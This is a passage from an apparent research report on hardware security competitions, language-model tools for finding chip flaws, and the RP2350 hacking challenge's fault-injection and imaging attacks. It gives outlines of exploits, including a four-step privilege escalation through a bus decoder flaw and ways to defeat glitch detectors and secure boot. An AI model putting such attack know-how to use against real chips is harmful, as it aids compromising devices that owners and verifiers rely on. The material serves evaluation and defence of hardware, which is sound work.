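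A human reader who sees two nearly identical names in security code will get suspicious. JasperGold missed the flaw, apparently because such tools handle multiple declarations of a parameter badly. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2018), an earlier draft of the study, is inconsistent about whether teams found the flaw. In one passage no team found it, and in another it is among the two flaws that teams detected most. The published version keeps only the second account, which agrees with the table in both versions.

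No team found the flaw in how the AES key was stored. Commercial chips usually store the key in fuses. When the chip starts, its firmware copies the key into registers and sets a filter so that only the AES engine can read them. PULPissimo has no such fuses, so the organisers imitated this arrangement by having the AES engine fetch its key from memory. Whether other software can read the key then depends on where the firmware puts it. Dessouky and colleagues attribute the miss to teams studying the RTL in isolation. But they acknowledge that one can't tell from the RTL alone whether the key is exposed, so a team would have needed to examine the firmware too to prove the flaw.

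The code that Dessouky and colleagues print has an easier flaw nearby. The AES engine's clock input is fixed at zero, so the engine would probably never run. This is most likely the flaw they list as a non-functioning cryptography module, which no team reported either. Anyone reading that line should have noticed it, but the teams had only eight hours and may not have got that far.

The third flaw was in the bus decoder, the circuit that checks whether a memory request has a valid address. If an error arrived while the decoder was still busy with an earlier request, it accepted the next request without checking it. Every team missed this. Dessouky and colleagues later worked out an attack that needs only two ordinary programs:

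1. Program A repeatedly requests an address that doesn't exist. It has told the operating system to pass it the resulting errors, which it ignores, so it keeps running and fills the bus with failing requests.
2. Program B makes one request for an address in protected memory.
3. The decoder should reject this request, but it is still handling A's errors and lets it through.
4. B uses the same trick to overwrite the operating system's record of its privileges, and gains full control of the machine.

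The decoder flaw involves one module with 227 lines of code. JasperGold caught it, but in the 2018 draft Dessouky and colleagues say this took "significant efforts" even though they knew the exact location. An attacker needs only one flaw this serious, so a team that finds half of the flaws on a list has not halved the danger.

### What makes a flaw hard to find

Dessouky and colleagues use "HardFails" for flaws that standard verification methods struggle to detect and that software can exploit. They identify four properties that make a flaw hard to detect, and one flaw may have several.

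Some planted flaws involve several modules at once. The organisers gave two peripherals overlapping address ranges, which let an untrusted peripheral reach the registers that control the whole chip. Each range looks reasonable on its own. To check the overlap, the formal verification tool JasperGold had to model 91 modules with about 10²⁰ possible states.

A program may extract a secret from the number of clock cycles an operation takes, even if the result is correct. Standard tools track where information flows, but not how long it takes. In another open-source processor, Ariane, Dessouky and colleagues noticed that a request for forbidden memory fails after a different number of cycles than a request for memory that isn't in use. A program that measures the difference can map memory it isn't allowed to access, which helps it defeat defences that put data at random addresses. Ariane's developers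 confirmed the flaw.

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When Ariane switches from the operating system back to an ordinary program, it leaves in the cache some instructions and data that it fetched with the operating system's privileges. The program may be able to infer something about them by timing its own requests. Dessouky and colleagues did not build a complete attack that exploits this. JasperGold and similar tools track the contents of registers but ignore caches.

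The AES key is an example of interaction between hardware and firmware. Whether the hardware is safe depends on how the firmware configures it, and the usual tools examine only the hardware.

The 2018 results give only weak support for the first property. Competitors found 9 of the 16 flaws that spanned more than one module (56%) and 10 of the 15 confined to one (67%). Finding two more of the multi-module flaws would have closed the gap. Competitors and JasperGold both found the overlap that involved 91 modules. Competitors missed the bus decoder flaw even though it was in a single small module, perhaps because it appears only when requests arrive in an unusual order.

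The 2018 competition provides no evidence about flaws that involve timing or cache state. Both examples come from Ariane, which was not a target that year, and none of the 21 planted flaws seems to depend on either property. Dessouky and colleagues also classify eight well-known attacks on commercial processors, including Spectre, Meltdown and Foreshadow, which extracted secrets from Intel's trusted execution environment. They conclude that all eight exploit timing or cache state, though they had to work from published descriptions because the processors' designs are secret. The 2018 detection rate therefore describes how well people find mistakes in access control, address ranges and passwords, not the kinds of mistakes behind these attacks.

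### Later editions

In 2019, 44 teams entered and 14 of them, from three continents, reached a 33-hour final. Intel's *Raising Awareness of Hardware Security Weaknesses* identifies the target as an SoC based on CVA6, formerly called Ariane. The winning team consisted of Texas A&M students and an employee of Tortuga Logic, which sells software for tracking where secrets travel in a design. The employee told Semiconductor Engineering that the software gave the team a definite advantage and that they won by a large margin, though they also found many flaws by reading code. Holcomb pointed out that the Texas A&M students had scored well the year before without her. Texas A&M was also one of the organisers, and the article does not explain how the organisers kept organising and competing separate.

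The organisers then took the format to other conferences. According to Paria and colleagues, HACK@SEC ran at the USENIX Security Symposium from 2020 to 2022. HACK@CHES was held at a conference on cryptographic hardware in 2021 and 2025, and HACK@DATE began at a European design conference in 2025. Turner (2021) reports in *Graduate students awarded second place at world's largest hardware security competition* that HACK@SEC 2021 was held online with 33 teams.

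In 2018 the teams brought their own tools, while *Trusting the trust anchor* (2022) describes a competition that gave participants industry-standard verification tools in a ready-made environment. This difference makes it harder to compare results across years. If later teams found a larger share of the flaws, the reason might be better tools, longer finals or easier flaws.

By 2024 the target was an altered version of OpenTitan, a root-of-trust design much closer than PULPissimo to what AI verification would rely on. Paria and colleagues took part in Hack@DAC in 2024 and 2025 and in HACK@CHES in 2025, and some of the flaws they describe would be serious in a chip that has to produce trustworthy attestations. One let software read the secret key of the circuit that computes authentication codes, and another let it read parts of the AES key. A third skipped an integrity check on the boot memory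 under certain test conditions, which would undermine secure boot if an attacker could create those conditions. The largest groups in their classification were failures to erase sensitive data and failures to keep it from leaking.

| Event | Design | Teams | Final round | Planted flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack@DAC 2018 | Pulpino, then PULPissimo | 54 | 8 hours | 10 of 21 |
| Hack@DAC 2019 | SoC based on CVA6 | 44 (14 in the final) | 33 hours | – |
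| HACK@SEC 2021 | – | 33 | 11–13 August, online | – |
| Hack@DAC 2023 | – | – | 48 hours | – |
| HACK@DATE 2025 | – | – | 48 hours | – |
| Hack@DAC 2025 | OpenTitan | – | 22–24 June | – |
| HACK@CHES 2025 | OpenTitan | – | – | – |

A dash means that no figure was found. Detection rates are the most serious omission. The organisers know which flaws they planted and have every team's reports, so they could calculate a rate for each year. A series of rates for OpenTitan would be more useful for judging security chips than the 2018 result.

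The total number of participants is also unclear. DAC counts "several hundred contestants" since 2018, while Dark Reading's *Intel Harnesses Hackathons to Tackle Hardware Vulnerabilities* claims thousands of engineers since 2017.

Prize money seems to be a small part of these competitions. DAC's 2025 announcement promises the winners an award ceremony but doesn't mention a sum. City University of Hong Kong's *Silver Award at Hack the Silicon* says the Chinese company Huawei granted a silver award at HACK@CHES 2025, but doesn't give an amount either. Students may compete mainly for the experience and recognition.

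The conference listed the competition again for 2026, along with Texas A&M SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge*, in which the attackers are AI systems.

### Are planted flaws like real ones?

Flaws written for a competition may well be easier to find than those that survive in a real product. In their 2018 draft, Dessouky and colleagues themselves describe several of the planted flaws, including the always-true setting, as "trivial". Competitors also know that there is something to find, unlike reviewers of a commercial design.

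Teams may even have been able to find flaws by comparing the competition's version of PULPissimo line by line with the original source code, which was public. This would have revealed every change to existing code, including the one in the bus decoder. No team reported the decoder flaw, so probably either nobody did this or the rules forbade it. The same comparison is possible for OpenTitan, and organisers who want to measure skill at finding flaws have to prevent it.

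OpenTitan's own tests raise a similar problem. Paria and colleagues found several flaws by running the tests that come with the design and investigating the failures. Engineers on the real OpenTitan run those tests too, so they would probably find such flaws early, and the flaws that reach a finished chip are the ones the tests miss.

Some planted flaws also look more like sabotage than an engineer's mistake. OpenTitan has a circuit that should raise an error when its control logic enters an illegal state. The competition's version added a counter that delays the error until the count passes a threshold. Such flaws make the exercise less realistic for an ordinary chip maker, but they may make it more realistic for AI verification, since a government that controls the chip's designer could order something very similar.

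The organisers say they base their flaws on real ones. The published table lists at least one entry from the public register of known vulnerabilities beside 18 of the 21 planted flaws. According to Dessouky and colleagues, other flaws came from security engineers who had seen similar mistakes and fixed them before manufacture. This shows that simple mistakes get into products, so it is fair to include them in a test.

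But the resemblance can be loose. They give the example of a flaw in the boot memory of an Nvidia mobile processor, which let people hack a popular games console through its USB port. That was a buffer overflow in a recovery mode. The corresponding entry in PULPissimo is a boot memory too small to hold the security code. Both concern boot memory, but someone who can find one of them won't necessarily find the other. (This is also one of the entries that the text calls native.)

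The number of planted flaws is also unrealistic, and having so many can make them harder to find. The organisers put five into the debug unit's password checker and the code around it, which together have fewer than 500 lines. One made the checker ignore the last of the password's 32 bits, which halves the number of passwords an attacker has to try. Another was an overflow in the counter that steps through the bits. Competitors missed both of these but found the other three. Dessouky and colleagues think the other flaws in the checker helped to hide the overflow.

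They also argue that their results are a best case for the methods that teams used, because commercial chips are much more complex than PULPissimo. But teams had only eight hours in the final, whereas a chip maker's reviewers have months and know their own product, and a state that wants to cheat on an agreement could take years. The short final probably makes the results understate what such an attacker would find, while the simplicity of the design and of some of the flaws makes them overstate it. We don't know which effect is larger, so it would be a mistake to apply the 48% to any real chip.

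The competitions also have uses that depend less on realism. They supply chip designs with known flaws, which researchers need to compare their tools. *The Hack@DAC Story*, a talk the organisers gave at Black Hat Asia in 2024, points out that very few open designs come with a list of known flaws. Intel has also used code from the 2019 target as an example in a public catalogue of hardware weaknesses, so that engineers can see what a particular mistake looks like.

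Native flaws, which nobody planted, are the best evidence that competitors can find real mistakes. The ten on the 2018 list include a fault that can make the processor hang, a way to inject code through the register file, and an unconnected signal that prevents the processor from using one of its memory protections. The organisers reported some of the ten to PULPissimo's designers. This is an impressive result for a few hours' work on a design that many people already used.

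The ten flaws are not equally serious. One is that the JTAG port has no password, which breaks the competition's rules, but the original designers may never have intended to require one. Another is a memory range that doesn't match the documentation. Dessouky and colleagues write in their 2018 draft that this range overlaps with no other and that the mismatch mainly reduces the amount of usable memory.

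In 2019 students also found flaws that the organisers had accidentally introduced while preparing the target, which Holcomb said had surprised the organisers. Although they had chosen every planted flaw themselves, their list of the design's flaws was incomplete.

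## Automated tools and AI systems on the competition designs

Competition designs remain useful for testing new tools after the competition ends. The organisers know most of a design's flaws, so researchers can count how many of these a tool finds and how many false alarms it raises. In 2025 and 2026, several groups used competition designs to test language models. The models found about half of the planted flaws when they couldn't simply compare the design with the original code to locate them.

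### How a competition becomes a benchmark

In *Security Properties for Open-Source Hardware Designs*, Rogers, Shakeel and colleagues (2024) count 31 known flaws in the 2018 Hack@DAC target, 66 in the 2019 target and 99 in the 2021 target. The organisers released the designs and described the flaws in English, but did not identify the faulty lines. One description from 2021 reads "Some of the register lock registers are not locked by register locks". Anyone who wanted to test a tool first had to work out which code the description referred to.

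To save others this work, Rogers and colleagues wrote and published 51 assertions for the three designs. An assertion is a line of code that specifies something the chip must always do, and a verification tool raises an error if the design violates it. The assertions make it easier to compare tools fairly, but publishing them also put some of the answers online, where they may end up in the training data of language models.

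### How each method looks for a flaw

Simulation runs the design on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A failed test gives a concrete record of what went wrong, although some failures turn out to be mistakes in the test. Simulation covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

Formal verification starts from a property that an engineer states, such as "software can never read this key". If the property is false, the tool returns a sequence of inputs that violates it. Some tools can also trace information. The engineer marks one register as secret and another as public, and the tool searches for a path between them. Both methods require someone to state the right property, which was the main obstacle in 2018.

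Hardware fuzzing feeds the design large numbers of semi-random inputs and builds on those that reach parts of the circuit earlier inputs missed. The fuzzer detects failures by checking assertions or by comparing the design with a reference model, a simpler software version of the same processor. The comparison can't catch mistakes in features that the reference model leaves out. For example, two widely used models of RISC-V processors fix certain performance counters at zero, so comparing a design with them can't reveal errors in how it handles overflow in those counters.

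In language-model review, the model reads the code and its documentation and flags lines that look wrong. It can draw on signal names, comments and general knowledge of what a key register is for, so nobody has to specify a property to check first. But it may report flaws that don't exist. Newer systems use agents, which are language models that can run tools, read the results and decide what to do next.

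### What each method exposed in OpenTitan

Paria and colleagues, from the University of Florida and George Mason University, used all four methods in the competitions they entered in 2024 and 2025. They also used linting, which automatically scans source code for suspicious patterns, such as a signal that never receives a value.

| Method | Examples of flaws it exposed |
|---|---|
| Simulation | AES engine fails to erase key material; debug functions stay on in production |
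| Formal verification | Software can read parts of the AES key and the HMAC key |
| Linting | Power manager skips an integrity check on the boot memory |
| Fuzzing | Health test for the random number source never reports a failure |
| Review by GPT-4o | Protection against power measurements on the AES engine can be switched off |

The last flaw concerns masking, which mixes random values into the AES calculation so that the chip's power use doesn't reveal the key. The organisers had fixed a setting so that the masks could be overridden. An ordinary test would probably miss this because the engine would still encrypt correctly, but a reader who knows what masking is for can see the problem in one line of code.

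Another flaw shows how the methods work together. OpenTitan's HMAC block computes authentication codes with a secret key, and software can erase the block's secrets by writing to a register called WIPE_SECRET. The block should ignore a malformed write. In the competition's version, an error in the write turned the erase signal on. The team's procedure for such a flaw was roughly as follows:

1. They gave GPT-4o the relevant code, a list of the secrets it handles, the access rules and descriptions of common hardware weaknesses.
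2. The model proposed a candidate flaw, in this case that the erase signal depended on the error signal in the wrong way.
3. The model wrote a property to test this, for instance that the erase signal must stay off during an error.
4. The team checked the property with conventional tools, since properties written by language models often name the wrong signal or mishandle the clock or a reset.
5. A language model wrote a test that sent the block a malformed write. In simulation, the block's output and its error interrupt confirmed the flaw.

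Formal verification and linting also exposed this flaw, and formal verification exposed the readable HMAC key, the third flaw listed for GPT-4o in the study. Of the three, only the masking flaw was not also listed under another method.

Paria and colleagues list representative findings but give no detection rates or counts of false alarms, so we can't tell how well GPT-4o performed. GPT-4o also dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to what current models can do.

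### Agents on the 2025 designs

In *MARVEL*, Collini, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 agents on 12 blocks of the OpenTitan design from the 2025 HACK@DATE final. A supervising agent read the documentation, drew up security goals and assigned the checks to six other agents, whose tools included a linter, a simulator and a formal verification program.

The agents found 19 (49%) of the 39 known flaws in the 12 blocks. Of their 51 reports, 19 described real flaws, 14 were warnings about something relevant but not exploitable, and 18 were false. Collini and colleagues give the precision as 51%, which leaves out the warnings; with them included, it is 37%.

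The agents found all nine flaws in four of the blocks but only one of ten in the controller for the one-time programmable memory, which stores the keys that OpenTitan uses to check its boot software. A verifier would care a great deal about that block, so the average of 49% somewhat overstates how useful the agents are.

Nine of the 18 false reports came from the three blocks that had no known flaws. *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026) describes the same problem in modules with no known weaknesses, where the model misclassified intended behaviour as insecure. Competition designs have unusually many flaws, so the share of false alarms would probably be higher on a commercial chip.

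The search was very cheap. Each block cost about $3 and took 18 to 53 minutes:

- all 12 blocks: 12 × $3 = $36, in about six hours
- per real flaw: $36 ÷ 19 ≈ $2
- checking the reports, at the 20 minutes each that Collini and colleagues assume: 51 × 20 minutes = 17 hours

The $36 does not include licences for the commercial verification tools, and paying an engineer to check the reports would cost far more than the model.

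### Reading the code or comparing it

According to *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the organisers always knew that competitors could compare OpenTitan's public code with the competition's version. The organisers relied on the rule that teams must explain each flaw's impact and demonstrate an exploit. This used to require real understanding, but a language model can now write a convincing report about any line that differs between the two versions.

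Rostami and colleagues, several of whom help run the competitions, tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 flaws from the three 2025 competitions. In one setup, the model received only the differences between the flawed and original code. In three others, it received the flawed code and related material retrieved by a search system, such as the original code, the project's history or descriptions of known weaknesses. The models found 83% of the flaws from the differences alone and 75–77% with the search system.

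Rostami and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the code around the flaws without changing what it did, for instance by renaming signals and rearranging logic. A formal check confirmed that each rewritten version was equivalent. The rewriting added many harmless differences, which made comparison with the original much less useful. They repeated the test with two of the setups:

| Material given to the model | Flaws found before → after | Correct reports before → after |
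|---|---|---|
| Differences only | 83% → 54% | 67% → 16% |
| Flawed code plus search, with descriptions of weaknesses | 77% → 49% | 69% → 15% |

If each flaw found corresponds to one correct report, the first setup went from about 62 reports with 20 false alarms to about 175 reports with 148 false alarms.

Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models were comparing code rather than reasoning about security. The rise in false alarms is good evidence that the models relied heavily on comparison. But they still found about half of the flaws after the code was rewritten, which is hard to explain if they could only compare code. The rewriting also deliberately obscured clues that a careful human reader would use, so some of the decline may mean only that the code had become harder to understand. The study gives no figures for human competitors on the rewritten code.

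Collini and colleagues' agents found a similar share of flaws, 49%, in a design from one of the same three competitions. They produced far fewer false alarms, perhaps because they could check possible flaws with conventional tools. The teams in Hack@DAC 2018 found 48% of the planted flaws, but in a different design with different flaws, so the similar percentages don't show that agents match human teams.

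### Have the models seen the answers?

A high score by a current language model on the 2018 design, or on the other designs that Rogers and colleagues annotated, is weak evidence of skill because the flaws may have been described in its training data. The 2018 design's flaw list has been public since 2019.

The 2025 designs are less likely to have been in the model's training data. Collini and colleagues say that neither the HACK@DATE design nor its list of flaws is public. However, the training data probably included the original OpenTitan code, so the model might flag a line because it differs from the original, even if the agents aren't given that code.

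Flaws that nobody knew about when a model was trained are a better test of whether it can find flaws without remembering them. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) tested two Gemini models on 34 security flaws in the firmware of Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data centre chips. Developers had fixed all 34 after the models' training cutoff. The system's agents found 17 with Gemini 4 Argon and 10 with the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single agent without the system's project-specific guidance and review stages found at most 12 with Argon and 7 with Flash. With only one run of each, luck may have affected the results, but finding half of such recent flaws suggests that memory doesn't explain everything.

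In the same test, suppressing false alarms also discarded real flaws. The Flash agents initially spotted 18 of the 34 flaws, but a sceptical reviewing agent dismissed eight of those. A maintainer with little time may accept that loss in return for fewer false alarms, while an attacker might prefer to skip the review and check more candidates.

### New flaws in real designs

The Caliptra test involved firmware, but MacDonald and colleagues tested RTL. They scanned the top level of the real OpenTitan chip once with Gemini 3.8 Flash, at a cost of $146. The scan covered 100 files and produced five findings. The agents reproduced all five in simulation, and OpenTitan's maintainers confirmed each as a previously unknown security flaw, which is a striking result for a mature security chip. Nobody knows how many flaws the scan missed, and the definition of a flaw included missing safeguards that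 an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as physical access.

Flash is a current model, but the study tested Google's stronger Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 only on firmware. The detection rates on competition designs come from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, so they are better read as a lower bound on what an attacker can do now.

*VSpector* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2026) used another inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to check two processors, CVA6 and XiangShan, against the written RISC-V specification. CVA6 was the basis of the 2019 competition target, and XiangShan is a faster and more complex design. The system split the specification into separate rules, found the code that implemented each rule and checked whether the code broke it. After an automatic review, 217 reports remained, of which 148 (68%) were correct. The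 correct reports covered 73 distinct bugs, 42 of them new. The whole search cost $909, or about $22 per new bug.

For comparison, Jia and colleagues ran a leading fuzzer on each processor for 24 hours, and it found none of the 42. One of the new bugs shows why. XiangShan has an instruction that clears outdated memory translations for one virtual machine. The hardware compared a 16-bit number from the program with a 14-bit machine identifier, although the specification says to ignore the two extra bits. If either bit was set, nothing matched and the old translations stayed in place. A fuzzer would have to:

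1. turn on memory translation for virtual machines;
2. load a translation;
3. change the table entry behind it;
4. issue the clearing instruction with one of the two bits set;
5. use the same memory again.

Random inputs rarely do all this in order, while a reader only has to notice that the two widths differ. But the fuzzer found four bugs that the language model missed, so the two methods complement each other. Many of the 73 bugs depart from the specification but have no obvious use to an attacker, so the total shouldn't be read as a count of security flaws.

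AI accelerators have had less attention. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used an automated system to examine the module of NVIDIA's open-source accelerator, NVDLA, that passes configuration requests to the rest of the accelerator. The system wrote and ran a test with 31 requests, and 30 of them reached other parts of the accelerator without any check on who had sent them. Whether this is a flaw depends on the surrounding chip, which may block untrusted requests before they arrive, so someone who knows how the whole chip fits together has to decide.

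### What cheap search does to participants and hours

Organisers often cite the number of participants and the hours they spent as evidence that an exercise was thorough, as DARPA did with FETT's 13,000 hours. These figures are much weaker evidence when a six-hour automated run costs $36 and one competitor can start a hundred of them, because an hour logged is no longer necessarily an hour of a skilled person's attention.

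A large number of participants could also hide a lot of duplicated work if most of them use the same model, although their findings wouldn't overlap completely because runs vary. When MacDonald and colleagues scanned the same Caliptra firmware five times with Gemini 3.8 Flash, they got 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one run. To let others judge the effort, organisers would need to publish which models the participants used, how many runs they made, what they spent and how long people took to check the reports.

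Older results lose value as well, because an attacker can now quite cheaply test a design more thoroughly than the people who failed to break it in 2020. Fourteen teams searched a chip based on CVA6 for 33 hours in 2019, and engineers have worked on the processor ever since. Yet at least 24 of the 42 new bugs that Jia and colleagues found were in CVA6, although some of them may have entered the code after 2019.

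Defenders can use the same tools before manufacture. MacDonald and colleagues report that three root-of-trust projects already run their system on proposed code changes and scanned more than 800 in four months. But after manufacture, the chip's owner can keep searching for bugs with each new generation of models. The owner needs the source code to do this, which gives some protection to closed commercial designs but not to the open-source devices that some AI verification proposals call for.

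## Prize challenges on manufactured chips

Contests on manufactured chips let entrants disturb a chip's voltage or measure its power use, which FETT and Hack@DAC did not allow. In August 2024, the computer maker Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350 Hacking Challenge, which offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from its new chip. Nobody claimed the prize in the first month, but by the end of the year four entrants had succeeded, each in a different way.

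### How physical attacks work

A chip computes correctly only while its supply voltage and clock stay within certain limits. Fault injection briefly pushes the chip outside those limits when a mistake would help the attacker. During secure boot, for example, a fault can make the processor skip the instruction to stop after a failed signature check, so the chip runs unsigned software.

Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* describes four ways to cause a fault: a brief change in the supply voltage, irregular clock signals, an electromagnetic pulse and a focused laser beam. Voltage faults need fairly cheap equipment, but they disturb a large part of the chip at once. An attacker can aim a pulse or a laser at a small area, though a laser requires removing part of the package to expose the silicon. Finding the right place, moment and strength takes many attempts and may ruin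 some chips.

In a side-channel attack, the chip works normally while the attacker records its power use or emissions during encryption or decryption. Each recording is called a trace. Power use depends very slightly on the data, so the attacker can guess a small part of the key, predict how the power would vary if the guess were right, and compare the prediction with the traces. Guessing a 128-bit key one byte at a time takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, instead of up to 2¹²⁸ for the whole key at once.

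The main obstacle is noise. Averaging *N* traces reduces random noise by a factor of √*N*. If the useful signal is a hundredth the size of the noise, the attacker needs about 100² = 10,000 traces to make the two equal. Most attacks on the AES cipher use hundreds of thousands or millions of traces, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025).

Masking raises that number by splitting each secret value into random shares:

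secret = share 1 XOR share 2

The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ. Each share is random on its own, so the attacker has to combine measurements of both, which multiplies the noise. In the example above, the signal would fall to roughly one ten-thousandth of the noise, and the attacker would need about 10,000² = 100 million traces. Recording them at a hundred traces a second would take about 12 days, which is not long for someone who owns the chip.

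### The terms of the RP2350 challenge

The RP2350 is a microcontroller, a small processor for devices such as locks, toys and sensors. Each chip costs $1.10, so an attacker can ruin a hundred for about $110.

The chip has unusually strong protection against faults for its price. Glitch detectors halt it when they sense a disturbance in the supply voltage. A redundancy coprocessor double-checks values in the boot code and adds random delays that make faults harder to time. The chip keeps its keys and security settings in one-time programmable memory made of antifuses, tiny elements that permanently change from insulating to conducting when programmed.

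Before the launch, Raspberry Pi hired two well-known specialists in hardware attacks, Thomas Roth and Colin O'Flynn, to test these features. It then set up the contest with Roth's company, Hextree. According to Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip?*, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from the one-time programmable memory within 30 days. Hackaday's *Can You Hack The RP2350?* (2024) describes two protections for the 128-bit secret, secure boot and a lock on its memory page.

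Nobody had claimed the prize by 7 September. Raspberry Pi doubled it to $20,000 and moved the deadline to 31 December, which extended the contest from 30 days to 145.

Entrants followed the organisers' instructions to store the secret on their own chips, turn on secure boot and lock the chip. Because they already knew the secret, reporting it didn't prove that an attack had worked, so judges had to examine each method. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* (2024) assigned this to three judges, one of them independent and with the deciding vote. The rules excluded the company's own staff and residents of several countries, including Russia and Iran. The exclusion by country was probably due to sanctions, but it also kept out some people a Western chip maker might most want to hear from.

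The rules of Raspberry Pi's challenge promised only one prize. In January 2025, the company announced the results in *Security through transparency* and said it would pay all four successful entrants in full, for a total of $80,000. It did not say how many people had tried.

### Five attacks

Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had also paid to evaluate the chip, found a fifth attack outside the contest. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper by the people behind all five attacks, describes them together.

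| Found by | Cause of the fault, or method | Protection that failed | Fixed in the next revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Loss of voltage | Check on the security settings at start-up | Yes |
| Marius Muench | Voltage glitch | Reboot function in the boot code | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser | Signature check | Yes |
| IOActive | Imaging with an ion beam | Secrecy of the antifuse memory | No |
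| Hextree (paid evaluation) | Two electromagnetic pulses | Lock on the memory page | Yes |

Cullen attacked the chip as it read its security settings, the first thing it does when it starts. To detect a loss of power, the chip also reads a fixed check value next to the settings. But if the memory loses power right after this check, it can keep returning the check value, which the chip then loads as its settings. The bits of the check value happened to switch on the debug port and a pair of processor cores that the owner had supposedly disabled for good. A different check value might have switched on nothing useful, and Cullen acknowledged a significant amount of luck in the abstract for the 38C3 talk *Hacking the RP2350*.

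Muench made the chip reboot in a special mode that runs code from a chosen address without checking its signature. Raspberry Pi had hardened the code that receives a reboot command, but not the function that carries it out, which relied on the earlier code to reject anything dangerous. The glitch detectors should have helped, but according to the slides by Muench and colleagues, they were calibrated for the chip's normal 150-megahertz clock, while this part of the boot code runs on a slower one.

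Courdesses used a laser to make the chip check the signature on a different, properly signed piece of data and then run the unsigned software. The Hextree team used electromagnetic pulses to disturb two instructions in one function, which left the protected page of memory unlocked.

Three attacks got around the glitch detectors in different ways. Muench's faults occurred at a clock speed for which the detectors were not calibrated, Hextree's were too local to disturb them, and Courdesses chose a laser to avoid them. The detectors probably stopped some cruder attempts. Hextree found that at the highest sensitivity they caught many voltage glitches, but missed enough to make an attack feasible with some effort. It also found that attackers could measure the coprocessor's random delays through a side channel, which makes the delays much less of an obstacle.

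IOActive, a security company, didn't inject a fault at all. Its team used a focused ion beam to produce images in which programmed and unprogrammed antifuses look different. The images could not separate two neighbouring cells, so they showed only whether at least one of the pair held a 1. Suppose that both cells in each pair belong to the secret and that its bits are random:

- about 16 of the 64 pairs read 0, which reveals both bits;
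- about 48 pairs read 1, which leaves three possibilities each;
- 3⁴⁸ ≈ 2⁷⁶ possible secrets remain.

That is far fewer than 2¹²⁸ but still too many for most attackers to try. Raspberry Pi wrote that IOActive had "(almost)" demonstrated extraction, and that further work with the ion beam might separate the cells.

IOActive's entry probably didn't satisfy the rules as written, which required entrants to get past secure boot, run unsigned code and use that access to read the secret. IOActive did none of these. Raspberry Pi was right to pay anyway, since this is the only one of the five weaknesses that it has not been able to fix in the chip. A vendor that applied the same rules strictly could have rejected the entry and reported one fewer break.

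### What the attacks cost

The artifact appendix by Muench and colleagues lists the type of equipment each attack needs. Two attacks need a voltage fault setup, one needs an electromagnetic pulse generator, one needs a laser, and one needs a focused ion beam. Cullen's attack and the laser attack also require irreversible changes to the chip.

The price of laser equipment used to be an obstacle for anyone without a professional laboratory. Butts, in *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking*, reports that commercial equipment costs up to $150,000, while a home-built alternative that two researchers were developing would cost about $500. Courdesses built a laser system from scratch for the challenge, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) cites that system as an example of a trend that has brought the cost below €1,000.

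Using the ion beam is still expensive. Keysight estimates that the machine and its operator cost $400 to $600 an hour, and each chip takes several days. Three eight-hour days would cost $9,600 to $14,400, a large part of the $20,000 prize. A company with its own machine can afford this for the publicity, and a government can afford to do it repeatedly.

Equipment prices do not include the cost of labour. Muench called the challenge "a multi-month project" with many dead ends. Most of that work went into finding the weakness, so repeating an attack after it has been published costs much less.

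Raspberry Pi said afterwards that it had lowered its estimates of how well the glitch detectors work, how hard it is to inject several faults despite uncertain timing, and how much a laser attack costs. Designers use these estimates to decide which attackers to plan for, so correcting them may help the company more than fixing the individual flaws.

### The repaired chip

The revised chip, called A4, went on sale at the end of July 2025, a little over six months after the results. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the company changed only some of the chip's wiring layers. That was enough to replace the boot code, which this chip holds in its wiring, and to repair the circuit around the one-time programmable memory. These changes fixed the weaknesses that Cullen, Muench, Courdesses and Hextree had used.

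Raspberry Pi stopped making the original version, A2, and withdrew the unsold stock, but it could not repair the chips people already had. It had sold more than half a million of its own boards in the chip's first year. Owners could block Muench's and Hextree's attacks by permanently switching off certain features, though blocking Hextree's also meant they could no longer update firmware over USB. They had no defence against Cullen's attack or the laser attack. Most of these boards belong to hobbyists who never turn on secure boot, so the practical harm was probably small.

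An intermediate version, A3, had only some of the fixes, and Raspberry Pi planned to use about 30,000 of these chips in its own boards. Anyone who wants to rely on a remote RP2350 therefore has to know its revision, because a chip made after the contest may lack some of the fixes.

For the antifuse memory, the company recommends storing each bit as a pair of cells, either 01 or 10. Every pair then has exactly one programmed cell, so images like those IOActive produced would look the same whatever the secret was. In case an attacker learns to tell the two cells apart, the company also suggests storing a much larger block of data and computing the secret from all of it, so that the attacker has to read every cell correctly.

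### How long the first break took

Nobody had claimed the prize by the original deadline of 7 September. If Raspberry Pi had closed the contest then, the public would not have learned of the five weaknesses that came to light over the next four months. Raspberry Pi extended the deadline in a post titled *30,000 badges and still no hack?* The title refers to DEF CON, where the contest began and attendees received electronic badges containing the chip.

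Not everyone with one of the thirty thousand badges attacked the chip. One reader commented under the post that he hadn't wanted to make permanent changes to his badge and couldn't buy a separate board in the United States until the week before. If many others were in the same position, the first month was a weaker test than its length suggests.

The extension changed both the time allowed and the prize money, so nobody can say for certain which produced the results. Time probably mattered more, since Muench's work alone took several months.

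The date of the first success is also uncertain. Cullen presented his attack at a hacker congress in the last days of December, but he must have found the weakness earlier. Tom's Hardware reported the attack as a possible win before the official results, in *It looks like the Raspberry Pi RP2350 Hacking Challenge may have been*. The original offer rewarded the first person to succeed, but the final rules let the judges choose among all valid entries, so an entrant who succeeded in October had little reason to hurry. The first break therefore took between one month and just under five.

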